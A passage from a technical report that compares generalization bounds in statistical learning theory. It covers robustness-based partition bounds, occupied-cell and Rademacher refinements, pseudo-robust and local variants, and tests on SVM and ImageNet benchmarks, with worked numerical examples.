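Suppose three cells have probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, contain 52%, 31% and 17% of the sample, and have average losses of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.6. The true risk is 0.23 and the intermediate quantity is 0.216, a difference of 0.014. The proof bounds this difference by the sum of the absolute discrepancies between the cell probabilities and the sample shares, which is 0.06.

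The average losses $a_i$ depend on the sample because the algorithm chose the classifier after seeing the sample. The proof handles this by bounding the discrepancies in all the cells at once, whatever the losses are, so the result holds for every classifier simultaneously, provided that $\varepsilon$ is the variation of that classifier's own loss. Xu and Mannor use this to suggest training by minimizing the average, over training examples, of the worst loss in each example's cell.

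Sometimes the right number of cells becomes clear only after training. For this case, Xu and Mannor fix one partition in advance for each $K$ and split the failure probability among these partitions, as structural risk minimization (SRM) does among its classes. Giving each $K$ a share of $\delta/(K(K+1))$ loosens the bound only slightly. With 200 cells, 10,000 examples and $\delta=0.05$, the square-root term in the bound rises from 0.168 to 0.174.

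### Counting cells and counting classifiers

The partition bound for majority voting on the 10 × 10 grid, which has 100 input cells and 200 labelled cells, is also 0.168. The true risk may therefore exceed the training error by up to 16.8 percentage points.

The older theory handles the same classifier without any notion of robustness. A grid of 100 squares allows $2^{100}$ labellings, which is a finite list, and majority voting returns the one with the lowest training error. Hoeffding's inequality with the usual correction for a list gives a margin of

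$$\sqrt{\frac{100\ln2+\ln20}{20{,}000}}\approx0.060.$$

The bound without a complexity term for the class is 2.8 times as loose as the bound that counts the classifiers in the class. Both bounds contain the number of grid squares under the square root.

Most of the difference comes from a factor of 2 in the proof. Qian, Fruit and colleagues (2020), in *Concentration Inequalities for Multinoulli Random Variables*, note that when the weights $a_i$ lie between 0 and $M$, the largest possible value of $\sum_ia_i(\mu_i-N_i/m)$ is half of $M\sum_i|\mu_i-N_i/m|$. The discrepancies sum to zero, so putting weight $M$ on the positive ones and 0 on the rest gives exactly half. This lowers 0.06 to 0.03 in the three-cell example and 0.168 to 0.084 on the grid.

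The remaining factor of 1.4 comes from the labels. Any labelling of the grid errs on exactly one of the two labelled cells in each square. The partition proof covers all $2^{200}$ unions of labelled cells, including those that contain both labelled cells of a square or neither, and no labelling has such a union as its error set.

Xu and Mannor call their bound optimal for majority voting because, in the worst case, no method can bring the excess error below the order of $\sqrt{K/m}$. The bound for $2^K$ classifiers has the same order, so this optimality does not favour either approach. They write that if a method has a small VC dimension, or is stable or sparse, an analysis that uses this property may give a tighter result, and that the robustness argument may be the best choice for methods with none of these properties.

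When the data are spread evenly over the cells, a bound on the total discrepancy must grow with the square root of the number of cells, $K$. In 2017, Shipra Agrawal and Randy Jia published an inequality without $K$, for use in reinforcement learning, which limited the total discrepancy to $\sqrt{2\ln(1/\delta)/m}$. Qian and colleagues showed that it is false. For equally likely cells and large samples, the average total discrepancy is about $\sqrt{2(K-1)/(\pi m)}$. With 200 cells and 10,000 examples, this average is 0.113, but the inequality would limit the total to 0.024 with 95% confidence. Agrawal and Jia acknowledged the error.

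### Counting only the occupied cells

Real data are rarely spread evenly. Refining the grid to 100 × 100 gives 10,000 input cells and 20,000 labelled cells. If all 10,000 training pictures fall in 10 of the labelled cells, the partition bound is 1.67, which is vacuous, and the bound for $2^{10{,}000}$ classifiers is 0.59.

Kawaguchi and colleagues replaced $K$ by the number $T$ of cells that hold at least one training example. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the true risk exceeds the training error by at most

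$$\varepsilon+\zeta\left((\sqrt2+1)\sqrt{\frac{T\ln(2K/\delta)}{m}}+\frac{2T\ln(2K/\delta)}{m}\right).$$

Here $\zeta$ is the largest loss of the returned classifier. It replaces $M$, an upper limit on the loss of every classifier the algorithm might have returned. The change makes no difference for the 0-1 loss but can matter for the hinge loss, which has no upper limit. In the example, $\ln(2K/\delta)=13.6$ and the bound is 0.31.

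For each occupied cell, the proof uses a separate inequality to limit how far the cell's probability can exceed its observed share of the sample. It divides the failure probability among these $K$ inequalities, which introduces the logarithm of $K$. For the empty cells, the proof bounds only their total probability. The occupied cells contain the whole sample, so their observed shares add up to 1. If the true probabilities of the occupied cells add up to at least 0.9, the empty cells have a total probability of at most 0.1, however many there are.

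The lemma for the occupied cells has a slip in its constants. For a cell of probability $p$, Kawaguchi and colleagues substitute a deviation of $\sqrt{p\ln(K/\delta)/m}$ into a tail bound of the form $e^{-mx^2/(4p)}$, which gives a failure probability of $(\delta/K)^{1/4}$, not the $\delta/K$ that they state. Doubling the deviation fixes this. Carried through the proof, the correction changes $\sqrt2+1$ to $\sqrt2+2$ and raises the bound in the example from 0.31 to 0.43.

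The theorem as they state it is true all the same, and a shorter argument gives a smaller bound. This is an original calculation, not a result from the paper. Half the total discrepancy equals the observed share minus the probability of one particular set of cells, those whose observed share is above their probability. Every cell in that set is occupied, so the set has at most $T$ members. There are at most $K^j$ sets of $j$ cells. If we apply Hoeffding's inequality to each set of $j$ cells with failure probability $(\delta/2K)^j$, the failure probabilities of all the sets together add up to at most $\delta$. The true risk therefore exceeds the training error by at most

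$$\varepsilon+\zeta\sqrt{\frac{T\ln(2K/\delta)}{2m}},$$

which is 0.08 in the example. The argument is an ordinary count of a finite list in which sets of few cells get larger shares of the failure probability than sets of many, as in SRM.

The refinement helps only if few cells are occupied. If all 200 labelled cells of the coarse grid contain pictures, the published formula gives 1.38, compared with 0.17 for the partition bound it was meant to improve. Kawaguchi and colleagues show that if the cells' probabilities, ranked from largest to smallest, fall off exponentially, then $T$ grows only with the logarithm of the sample size and doesn't depend on $K$. For example, if the $k$th cell has probability proportional to $e^{-k/10}$, a sample of 10,000 occupies at most 97 cells with 95% confidence, even if the partition has billions.

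They also divided seven public image collections into cells of width 0.1 in every pixel, and found that only a small fraction of the cells were occupied. But the bound can still be too large for the sample size. Images in the MNIST collection of handwritten digits have 784 pixels, so the grid has $10^{784}$ input cells, and even the natural logarithm of this number is about 1,800. With 60,000 training images, the published bound exceeds 1 once four labelled cells are occupied, and the ten digits occupy at least ten because each has its own label.

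Randomly projecting the images onto three dimensions reduced the number of occupied cells to fewer than 30 out of 100. But such a projection can put quite different images in the same cell, and the classifier's loss may then vary greatly within it. Kawaguchi and colleagues compared $T$ with $K$ and left out $\varepsilon$ because it is the same in both bounds. The experiments therefore show that the new bound improves on the old one, but not that either is below 1. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) adds that nobody can compute such robustness-based bounds exactly from a training set. This is because $\varepsilon$ depends on the loss at points outside the sample.

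### Would a data-dependent penalty gain as much?

The bound for $2^{10{,}000}$ classifiers does not depend on the sample, so comparing it with a count of occupied cells is unfair. A penalty computed from the data, such as the Rademacher penalty that Lozano tested on the intervals problem, can also be smaller when some cells are empty.

Cohen, Kontorovich and Wolfer (2020), in *Learning discrete distributions with infinite support*, worked out the relevant case. They consider the Rademacher complexity of the class of all unions of cells. An empty cell has no random signs to match, so it contributes nothing. In a cell with $N_i$ examples, the signs add up to about $\sqrt{N_i}$ in size. With probability at least $1-\delta$, half the total discrepancy is then at most

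$$\frac1m\sum_i\sqrt{N_i}+3\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2m}}.$$

The total number of cells, which may be infinite, doesn't appear in the bound, even inside a logarithm. If the ten occupied cells hold 1,000 pictures each, the first term is 0.032 and the second is 0.041, for a total of about 0.07.

A grid classifier errs on a union of labelled cells, so the Rademacher bound for ordinary grid classifiers is also at most 0.07, and it needs no definition of robustness. Its first term shrinks when the data are unevenly spread across the cells. If one cell holds 91% of the pictures and nine others hold 1% each, the term falls from 0.032 to 0.019. A longer version of the theorem by Kawaguchi and colleagues gives a bound that shrinks in the same way.

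The table lists the bounds on the gap for 10,000 examples and 95% confidence, with $\varepsilon=0$ and losses of at most 1. The examples are spread evenly over all cells of the partition in the first column, and over only the occupied cells in the second.

| Method | 200 labelled cells, all occupied | 20,000 labelled cells, 10 occupied |
|---|---|---|
| Partition bound, Xu and Mannor | 0.17 | 1.67 |
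| Hoeffding's inequality for all grid labellings | 0.06 | 0.59 |
| Occupied cells, Kawaguchi and colleagues | 1.38 | 0.31 |
| Occupied cells, counting sets directly | 0.30 | 0.08 |
| Rademacher bound, Cohen and colleagues | 0.18 | 0.07 |

A data-dependent complexity penalty thus gains more than the refined robustness bound in this example, and it loses much less when all the cells are full. Cohen and colleagues also prove that no other way of estimating the cell frequencies and bounding the error from the data can improve on theirs by more than a constant factor. The refined bound improves on the original by using the sample. Nobody can compute such a bound before the data arrive, a drawback that Kawaguchi and colleagues acknowledge.

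### Margins

Majority voting comes with its own cells, but for other algorithms we have to find cells within which the loss varies little. A wide margin makes this possible. Suppose the predicted label does not change within a distance $\gamma$ of any training picture. If no cell is wider than $\gamma$, every picture in a cell that contains a training picture gets the same prediction as that training picture, and $\varepsilon=0$. This holds for decision boundaries of any shape.

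With $\gamma=0.1$, the seabass square needs 450 labelled cells, and 10,000 pictures give a bound of 0.25 on the gap. Xu and Mannor compare their bound with one that Peter Bartlett derived in 1998 from the fat-shattering dimension, and conclude that theirs is tighter by a logarithmic factor. In this example the difference is much larger. Bartlett's bound uses cells one-eighth as wide, so the square needs about 13,000 of them, and the bound is about 16.

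A straight boundary has a much better guarantee than either. The uniform bound for lines adds about $0.024\,C$ with 10,000 pictures, where $C$ is the unspecified constant of the fundamental theorem. Xu and Mannor concede that their bounds for the SVM and the lasso are not tight, because their argument uses the limited slope of the loss but not the fact that the classifier is linear.

### Neural networks

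Each unit in a feed-forward neural network computes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs and applies a fixed function to it. Let $\alpha$ be the largest sum of absolute weights entering any unit, and $\beta$ the steepest slope of the fixed function. If every feature of the input changes by at most $\gamma$, the weighted sum in each unit of the first layer changes by at most $\alpha\gamma$, and the unit's output by at most $\alpha\beta\gamma$. After $d$ layers, the output changes by at most $(\alpha\beta)^d\gamma$. When the loss is the absolute difference between the label and the output, the network is therefore robust with $\varepsilon = (\alpha\beta)^d\gamma$ on a grid of cells of width $\gamma$.

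The number of units per layer does not appear in the bound, so widening a network does not loosen it, provided that the absolute values of the weights entering each unit keep the same sum. Doubling the number of units while keeping the size of each weight doubles $\alpha$.

For three layers with $\alpha=2$ and $\beta=1$, keeping $\varepsilon$ at 0.1 requires cells of width 0.0125, which gives 12,800 labelled cells for the seabass square. Raising $\alpha$ to 4 multiplies the number of labelled cells by 64, to 819,200, and the required sample grows in the same proportion.

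Xu and Mannor use neural networks to show that robustness differs from having finite VC dimension. With no limit on the number of units, the class has infinite VC dimension, but the robustness bound is finite. Robustness also differs from stability. The lasso is robust but not stable, because the worst-case effect of deleting one example does not shrink as the sample grows. These examples don't show that complexity measures in general fail on wide networks. Xu and Mannor note that Bartlett had already found, using the fat-shattering dimension, that the size of the weights matters more than the number of units.

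The network example assumes a bounded data space. *Theoretical guarantees for neural estimators in parametric statistics* (2025), which concerns networks that estimate the parameters of a statistical model, avoids this assumption by using pseudo-robustness, a relaxed definition of robustness that exempts some training examples.

### Examples that depend on one another

To cover cases such as consecutive pictures of the same fish, Xu and Mannor extend their bound to Markov chains. They require a Doeblin chain. For some number of steps $q$, some $\alpha$ between 0 and 1 and some fixed distribution, an example drawn $q$ steps later must be at least $\alpha$ times as likely to land in any given region as a draw from that distribution, whatever the current example is. The true risk now refers to the distribution that the chain settles into, and the bound becomes

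$$\varepsilon+M\left(\frac{2q}{\alpha m}+\sqrt{\frac{2q^2\,(K\ln2+\ln(1/\delta))}{\alpha^2m}}\right).$$

Independent examples have $q=\alpha=1$, which gives the earlier bound plus the negligible term $2M/m$. If each picture instead has a 10% chance of showing a fresh scene and otherwise resembles the one before, then $q=1$, $\alpha=0.1$, and the square-root term is ten times as large. For majority voting on the 10 × 10 grid, 10,000 such pictures give a vacuous bound, and a million are needed to bring it back to 0.17.

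The extension to Markov chains is no harder for a finite list of classifiers than for a partition. The proof replaces Hoeffding's inequality with a similar one for Markov chains and applies it to each of the $2^K$ unions of cells. One could apply the same inequality to each of the $2^{100}$ labellings of the grid. This weakens Xu and Mannor's argument that such flexibility is evidence that robustness is fundamental.

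The cell argument also bounds other summaries of the loss. With the numbers from the grid, the median loss on new examples is at most about the 67th percentile of the training losses, plus $\varepsilon$. If the water turns muddy after the labelling and the new pictures follow a different distribution, the bound on the average loss gains a term for the total change in the cells' probabilities. Changes in the distribution within cells do not affect this term, even if they are large.

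### Is robustness necessary for generalization?

Xu and Mannor describe robustness as "a fundamental property that is required for learning algorithms to work", but the theorem behind this statement is about a different property, which they call weak robustness.

Weak robustness is defined for a learning method on a fixed infinite sequence of training examples, with the method trained on the first $m$ of them for each $m$. The method is weakly robust on this sequence if, for every $m$, there is a set $D_m$ of possible test samples of size $m$ that meets two conditions. As $m$ grows, the probability that a random test sample belongs to $D_m$ must tend to 1, and the largest difference between the average loss on a sample in $D_m$ and the training error must tend to 0. The theorem is that, for bounded losses, a method is weakly robust on a sequence exactly when its training error on that sequence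 converges to its true risk.

One half of the proof starts from weak robustness. The true risk is the expected average loss on a random test sample. A sample in $D_m$ has an average loss close to the training error, and the rare samples outside $D_m$ can change the expectation by at most $M$ times their probability. The true risk is therefore close to the training error.

For the other half, suppose the training error converges to the true risk. By Hoeffding's inequality, the average loss on a large test sample is almost certainly close to the true risk too, and so to the training error. Let $D_m$ be the set of all test samples whose average loss is close to the training error. This set meets both conditions.

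The definition requires the test error to be close to the training error for almost all test samples. By the law of large numbers, this is nearly the same as the conclusion. The definition does not mention cells, distances or neighbouring examples. Xu and Mannor suggest thinking of a sample in $D_m$ as a perturbed copy of the training sample, but the definition does not require the two to resemble each other.

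A method can be weakly robust even if tiny changes in the input reverse its answer. Suppose a classifier, fixed before seeing any data, answers "seabass" whenever the tenth decimal digit of the brightness is even. Changing the brightness by one part in ten billion can reverse the answer. If the digit has nothing to do with the fish, the true risk is 1/2. The training error also converges to 1/2 because the classifier is fixed, so the method is weakly robust. On a grid of rectangular cells, it would need about ten billion strips to have an $\varepsilon$ below 1.

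The cells in $(K,\varepsilon)$-robustness may have any shape, so its geometric meaning comes only from how they are chosen. If we put the examples that the decimal-digit classifier gets right in one cell and those it gets wrong in another, the method is $(2,0)$-robust. The same construction works for any classifier fixed in advance. If an algorithm chooses among several classifiers, the number of cells can grow exponentially, because each additional classifier can split every cell in two. A list of 20 classifiers may need $2^{20}$ cells, about a million, whereas the usual correction for a list of that size is $\ln20\approx3$.

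Than, Phan and Vu (2024) state in *Gentle Local Robustness implies Generalization* that a model can generalize well without coming from a robust algorithm. This is compatible with the theorem because by "robust" they mean $(K,\varepsilon)$-robust.

Xu and Mannor present weak robustness as a first attempt to characterize when a method generalizes. Unlike the standard notion of learnability, their theorem allows the rate of convergence to depend on the distribution. The theorem is correct, but it gives no way to verify weak robustness from a training sample. Verification would require knowing the average loss on almost every test sample, which would already reveal the true risk.

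## Overlapping classes: what one bad cell does to the partition bound

The partition bound uses a single ε for all the cells that hold training examples, so the worst of these cells determines ε. With the 0-1 loss, ε is either 0 or 1, so one bad cell makes the bound vacuous.

Suppose the seabass software reports only the size of each object, and sizes are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Objects smaller than 0.3 are never seabass, and objects larger than 0.8 always are. In between, the share of seabass rises linearly from 0 to 1, so both labels occur on half of the range. The best possible classifier, called the Bayes classifier, predicts "seabass" for sizes above 0.55, where more than half of the objects are seabass. It is wrong on a quarter of the pictures between 0.3 and 0.8 and on none of the others, so its true risk is 0.125.

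### One cut interval

Before seeing any data, we divide the range into ten intervals of width 0.1 and split each by label, which gives 20 cells. The threshold at 0.55 cuts the interval from 0.5 to 0.6. The classifier misclassifies a seabass of size 0.53 and correctly classifies one of size 0.57, although both belong to the same cell. A single training picture in this interval therefore makes $\varepsilon=1$, and a sample of 10,000 pictures has about 1,000 in it. If the training error is 0.125, the partition bound is $0.125+1+0.058=1.18$.

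A classifier that labels every picture "not seabass" has a smaller bound, 0.51. It errs on 45% of the pictures, but its loss is constant on every cell, so $\varepsilon=0$.

The VC bound avoids this problem. Thresholds have VC dimension 1, because no threshold can label the smaller of two objects seabass and the larger one not seabass. With 10,000 pictures, the uniform bound adds $0.02\,C$ to the training error. For thresholds, the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality gives an explicit number. It limits how far the observed share of examples below a threshold can differ from the probability of falling below it, for all thresholds at once. Applying it once to the seabass and once to everything else gives a margin of 0.030 at 95% confidence. The overlap raises the training error but not this margin, and the bound for the Bayes classifier is 0.155.

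Using finer cells doesn't fix the partition bound. We would need about 195,000 intervals to keep the cut interval empty with 95% probability, which would make the sampling term 7.4. Xu and Mannor's margin example reaches $\varepsilon=0$ because no training picture lies near the boundary. Here, both kinds of picture appear on both sides of 0.55, and the gap around it shrinks toward zero as the sample grows.

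### The claim about the Bayes classifier

*Gentle robustness implies Generalization* (2024), a preprint by Than, Phan and Vu, argues that when classes overlap, the earlier robustness-based bounds are vacuous for the Bayes classifier under every finite partition. Than and colleagues repeat the claim in the 2025 journal version and describe the result as "never known before".

Overlapping classes do not always make the partition bound vacuous. The bound is vacuous only if some cell with a training example contains both correct and incorrect predictions, and a partition can avoid this. The Bayes classifier depends on the distribution but not on the sample, so dividing the data space into the examples it classifies correctly and those it misclassifies gives $\varepsilon=0$. The same holds for any classifier fixed in advance. With 10,000 training pictures, the bound on the generalization gap is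 0.030.

That partition requires knowing the Bayes classifier, but an ordinary grid can also work by luck. Twenty intervals of width 0.05 have an edge at 0.55. If each interval is split by label, the loss is constant on all 40 cells and the bound on the true risk is 0.20, even though the classes overlap on half of the range.

As written, the preprint's definition of the overlapping area also makes that area empty for every distribution. The definition uses the margin at a point, which is the distance to the nearest point that a classifier labels differently, and it doesn't exclude constant classifiers, whose margin is infinite everywhere. The natural fix is to define the area as the set of inputs at which both labels have positive probability, but the two partitions above are still counterexamples under that definition.

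A weaker version of the claim is correct. If the cells divide only the inputs, any cell that reaches into the overlap contains an input that can have either label, and every classifier is wrong on one of the two. If the overlap has positive probability, then in any finite partition some cell contains a part of it with positive probability, and a large sample will almost surely include an example from that cell. So $\varepsilon=1$ for every classifier, including the Bayes classifier.

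When the cells also separate the labels, the partition bound is loose because the decision boundary crosses a cell. The classes' overlap only ensures that training examples lie close to that boundary. If the cells are chosen without knowing the classifier, the boundary will usually cross some of them. Majority voting avoids this because its boundary follows the cells by construction, and threshold classifiers can avoid it by using only multiples of 0.1 as thresholds. Moving the threshold from 0.55 to 0.5 raises the true risk from 0.125 to 0.130 but lowers the partition bound from 1.18 to 0.19.

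### Exempting some of the examples

Xu and Mannor had already published a repair in 2010. They call an algorithm pseudo-robust if the condition on the loss holds for all but some of the training examples. One may choose the exempt examples after seeing the sample, as long as the cells are fixed beforehand. If a fraction $q$ of the examples is exempt, then with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$|L-\hat L|\ \le\ (1-q)\,\varepsilon+M\left(q+\sqrt{\frac{2K\ln2+2\ln(1/\delta)}{m}}\right).$$

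The proof differs from the original in one step. Each ordinary example has a loss within $\varepsilon$ of the average loss in its cell, and each exempt example has a loss within $M$ of that average, because no loss exceeds $M$.

In the size example, we exempt the 10% of pictures with sizes between 0.5 and 0.6. The other cells have $\varepsilon=0$, so the bound on the true risk is $0.125+0.10+0.058\approx0.28$.

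Xu and Mannor apply the idea to classifiers that keep most training examples more than $\gamma$ from the boundary, and they exempt the rest. This doesn't require knowing where the cell borders lie, but it can exempt more examples than necessary. With $\gamma=0.1$ it exempts everything between 0.45 and 0.65, which is 20% of the pictures, and the bound rises to 0.38.

The repair was known well enough that a 2018 survey, *Generalization Error in Deep Learning*, restates both the definition and the bound. However, the survey equates pseudo-robustness with weak robustness, which involves no cells.

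### A separate ε for each cell

The preprint by Than, Phan and Vu offers a different repair, a local bound. Let $\varepsilon_i$ be the largest difference between the loss on a training example in cell $i$ and the loss on any other example in that cell. The local bound replaces $\varepsilon$ by the weighted sum

$$\sum_i\frac{N_i}{m}\,\varepsilon_i,$$

where $N_i$ is the number of training examples in the cell. A bad cell that holds 1% of the data then adds at most 0.01 to the bound when losses are at most 1.

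For the size example, the sum is $0.1\times1=0.10$, the same as pseudo-robustness gives. The two always agree for the 0-1 loss, because each $\varepsilon_i$ is then 0 or 1. The sum is therefore the share of training examples in cells where the loss varies, and these are the examples that pseudo-robustness has to exempt. Than and colleagues describe their bounds as provably tighter than the existing robustness-based ones. This term is tighter than its counterpart in the original partition bound, but for the 0-1 loss it is no tighter than the pseudo-robustness term from 2010.

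The weighted sum can be smaller than the pseudo-robustness term when losses take intermediate values. Suppose three groups of cells hold 60%, 30% and 10% of the examples and have $\varepsilon_i$ of 0.01, 0.1 and 0.5, with $M=1$. The weighted sum is 0.086. Pseudo-robustness uses one $\varepsilon$ for all non-exempt examples, and the best it can give is 0.19, with $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and the last group exempt.

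These comparisons use the same sampling term, 0.058, for every bound. The local bound comes with the refined term from *Robustness Implies Generalization via Data-Dependent Generalization Bounds*, which depends on the number of occupied cells. Using that term here would make the bound looser, because pictures fall in 15 of the 20 cells and the simpler form of the term is 0.26.

With the grid fixed, both repairs leave an extra 0.10 in the bound, however many pictures the camera takes. Than and colleagues promise bounds that converge to the true error of the best classifier, and for the local bound this requires the cells to shrink as the sample grows. Narrower intervals reduce the share of pictures in the cut interval but increase the sampling term. With 10,000 pictures, the sum of these two terms is smallest at about 25 intervals, where it is 0.127. With a million pictures, the smallest sum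 is 0.027, while the margin from the VC argument is 0.003. The sum shrinks like $m^{-1/3}$, compared with $m^{-1/2}$ for the VC bound. With $d$ features and evenly spread data, the same balancing gives a rate of $m^{-1/(d+2)}$, because a boundary crosses many cells at once.

### Averages in place of the worst case

The local bound assigns a cell the largest possible $\varepsilon_i$ even when the decision boundary crosses only a small part of it. A threshold of 0.501 would misclassify almost no seabass between 0.5 and 0.6, yet $\varepsilon_i$ would still be 1. Nuhu, Kebria and colleagues (2026), in *Upper Bounds on the Generalization Error of Deep Learning Models*, attribute much of the looseness of robustness-based bounds to the robustness term, particularly for the 0-1 loss. They scale that term by the numbers of stable and unstable samples in each region.

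The average-case version by Than, Phan and Vu replaces the largest difference in a cell with the average difference between a training example and a random new example from the same cell. In the size example, the Bayes classifier misses 45% of the seabass in the cut interval and wrongly accepts 45% of the other objects there. Two random pictures from one of these cells have different losses with probability $2\times0.45\times0.55=0.495$. The term is therefore about 0.05, half the local term, and the bound on the true risk is 0.23. For a threshold of 0.501, the term would be close to zero.

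The partition proof could also stop at its intermediate quantity, which weights the true average loss in each cell by the cell's share of the sample. This quantity converges to the true risk even on a fixed grid. But it already includes the errors on new examples that the bound is supposed to predict, so it does little to explain why a classifier generalizes.

The average-case term has a milder form of the same problem. Computing it requires the loss on examples outside the training sample and, unlike computing $\varepsilon_i$, the probability of those examples. A user with enough fresh labelled examples to estimate the term could apply Hoeffding's inequality to them directly, as with any held-out set.

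### Can the variation term go altogether?

Than and Phan (2025) try to remove this obstacle in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification*. Their theorem replaces the term for the variation of the loss within cells with one that depends on how the probability is spread over the cells, and it applies to any trained model.

The classifier that stores its training examples and predicts +1 everywhere else contradicts the theorem. With a million examples spread evenly between 0 and 1, 1,000 equal intervals, and the theorem's free constant $\gamma$ set to 1.1, the theorem bounds the true risk at about 0.13 with 95% confidence, but the true risk is 0.5. The computable bound that Than and Phan derive from the theorem fails on the same classifier.

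Judging by the proof sketch, the error seems to come from conditioning on the trained model and then bounding the deviation as if that model had been fixed before the sample was drawn. Once we know which examples the classifier stored, the sample is no longer a random draw. Hoeffding's inequality does not apply to learned classifiers for the same reason. The variation term in the other bounds accounts for this, because a classifier that is correct only at its training points has $\varepsilon=1$.

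### One trained model or a whole algorithm

Xu and Mannor define robustness as a property of an algorithm, and Than and colleagues call their own bounds "model-dependent" by contrast. The partition bound also applies to a single trained classifier, with that classifier's own $\varepsilon$, so the difference is smaller than it sounds.

Only a value of $\varepsilon$ computed before training is a property of the algorithm, and it can be far too large for the trained classifier. Xu and Mannor give such a value for a support vector machine whose objective is the mean hinge loss plus $c\|w\|^2$. With a Gaussian kernel of width 0.1, $c=0.01$ and cells of diameter 0.01, it is 1, because the norm of $w$ could be as large as 10. If the trained classifier has norm 2, its own $\varepsilon$ is at most 0.2.

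When a team chooses among models trained by one algorithm with the same settings, an $\varepsilon$ computed for the algorithm is the same for all of them, so the bound ranks them by training error alone. An $\varepsilon$ computed for each model can distinguish between them. The team also doesn't need to split the failure probability across the models, because the partition bound and the local bound with the same sampling term hold for all classifiers at once.

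A valid bound can still rank models badly. The table gives bounds on the true risk of four classifiers in the size example, assuming 10,000 pictures, the original 20-cell grid and training errors equal to the true risks. These bounds were calculated for this report, not taken from the papers.

| Classifier | True risk | Partition bound | Local or pseudo-robust | Average-case | VC bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
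| Seabass from 0.40 | 0.170 | 0.228 | 0.228 | 0.228 | 0.200 |
| Seabass from 0.50 | 0.130 | **0.188** | **0.188** | **0.188** | 0.160 |
| Seabass from 0.55 (Bayes) | **0.125** | 1.183 | 0.283 | 0.233 | **0.155** |
| Never seabass | 0.450 | 0.508 | 0.508 | 0.508 | 0.480 |

All the robustness-based bounds are lowest for the threshold at 0.50, which makes only slightly more mistakes than the Bayes classifier. But they are also lower for the threshold at 0.40 than for the Bayes classifier, although the threshold at 0.40 makes over a third more mistakes. Its only advantage is that it coincides with a grid line. The VC bound adds the same amount to every threshold's training error, so it ranks the thresholds by training error, which is the right order here.

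Than and Phan propose another criterion for choosing models, called alignment. For each occupied cell, it multiplies the average loss on new examples by the square root of the cell's share of the sample, then adds up the results. Lower values are better. Alignment ranks the three thresholds correctly in the size example, but it can fail elsewhere. Suppose one classifier is wrong throughout a single cell with 9% of the data, and another is wrong throughout four cells with 1% each. Their alignments are 0.3 and 0.4, so the criterion selects the classifier with 9% errors over the one with 4%. Estimating the average losses also requires held-out examples, and the error rate on those examples would rank the two classifiers without any cells.

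## Bounds computed on real data: support vector machines and image networks

Most tests of the bounds in earlier sections used small problems with known distributions. On real data, researchers compare each bound with the error rate on examples held out from training.

### Support vector machines on 13 problems

Rocchetta, Mey and Oliehoek (2023), in *A Survey on Scenario Theory, Complexity, and Compression-Based Learning and Generalization*, compared bounds for support vector machines (SVMs) on 13 public classification problems. The problems include telling handwritten 1s from 3s, detecting forged banknotes and predicting the winner of a match in the video game League of Legends. In each of 5,000 experiments, they picked a problem at random, kept between half and all of its features, and drew 5% to 35% of its examples, up to 2,000. The training sets had 18 to 2,000 examples and 3 to 970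 features. They trained a linear SVM on each set and computed four bounds at 99% confidence.

The VC bound is the training error plus a term that grows with the number of features. The margin bound, which is related to the norm-based bound behind structural risk minimization (SRM), depends on the norm of the weight vector times the length of the longest input. The compression bound depends on the number of support vectors, which are the training examples on or inside the margin, because training an SVM on these alone gives the same classifier as training it on the whole sample.

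The fourth bound comes from scenario theory, which studies optimization problems with randomly sampled constraints and bounds the probability that the solution violates a new one. An SVM has one constraint per training example, which requires a score of at least 1 on the correct side. The scenario bound depends only on the sample size, the confidence level and the number of support vectors.

The margin bound was vacuous in 98% of the experiments, the compression bound in 87% and the VC bound in 41%. Scenario theory gives a lower and an upper limit on the probability of a violation, and the interval between them was always narrower than [0, 1]. The scenario bound was the tightest in about 71% of the experiments.

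Even the tightest bounds were often far from the test error. Rocchetta and colleagues count a bound as good if it is less than 40 percentage points above the test error, so a bound of 49% for a classifier with 10% error would be good. By this standard, the scenario bound was good on eight of the 13 problems, the smaller of the VC and margin bounds on three, and the compression bound on two.

Much of this follows from the published formulas. For the handwritten digits, with half of the 784 pixels and all 2,000 examples, the VC bound adds 1.05 to the training error, so it is vacuous for every linear classifier. With 2,000 examples, the margin bound is vacuous once the norm of the weight vector times the length of the longest input reaches 10.

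The compression and scenario bounds use the same count of support vectors but give very different values. If 200 of 2,000 examples are support vectors, the compression bound adds 0.43 to a slightly enlarged training error, while the scenario bound is 0.13 in total. The compression argument divides the failure probability among all of the about $10^{281}$ possible sets of 200 examples.

The scenario bound has a different weakness because it limits the probability of a margin violation, and even an example with a score of 0.5 on the correct side counts as a violation. The bound is therefore never much below the share of support vectors, which is large when classes overlap. This fits the finding that the other bounds could be tighter when the test error exceeded about 0.2. The theorem also assumes that no single score has positive probability, which fails when features take only a few values,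 as in the logic puzzles that make up one of the 13 problems.

### Regularization in the SVM experiments

Rocchetta and colleagues set the regularization strength before computing these bounds, so none of the bounds determined it. Their objective multiplies the hinge loss by a constant $\rho$ instead of multiplying the norm by $c$, so $\rho=1/c$. They tried $\rho=1$, 100 and 5,000, so $c$ was at most 1. SRM's formula, $c=4R\sqrt m$, gives values between 17 and 179 for these sample sizes if the longest input has length 1.

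The SVMs in the comparison therefore had much lighter regularization than SRM prescribes. A light penalty lets the norm grow, which must account for some of the vacuous margin bounds. The experiments show that the margin bound is very loose for lightly regularized SVMs, but not how well an SVM would predict if $c$ were chosen by minimizing the bound. Among the tested values of $\rho$, the scenario bounds were much better than the rest at $\rho=100$ and above, and the complexity-based bounds were better on average at $\rho=1$.

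Rocchetta and colleagues varied the width of a Gaussian kernel on the League of Legends data and plotted the bounds beside the test error. The scenario bound followed the test error well, but the margin bound did not, because the norm tracked the test error while the training loss changed much more. Picking the width with the lowest scenario bound would probably have worked well on these data.

The comparison includes no robustness-based bound. The partition bound would have been hard to use on the League of Legends data, because cutting each of the 38 features in half already gives about 550 billion labelled cells. The banknote data has only four features, so the same cut gives 32 labelled cells and a sampling term of 0.33 with 480 examples. But the SVM's boundary would almost certainly pass through an occupied cell, which would make $\varepsilon=1$ under the 0-1 loss.

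### Twenty networks trained on ImageNet

Than and colleagues computed robustness-based bounds for 20 publicly available pretrained neural networks. The networks were trained on ImageNet's 1,281,167 labelled training images to classify photographs into 1,000 categories. They belong to four families (ResNet, VGG, DenseNet and Swin Transformer), and the largest has 143.7 million parameters.

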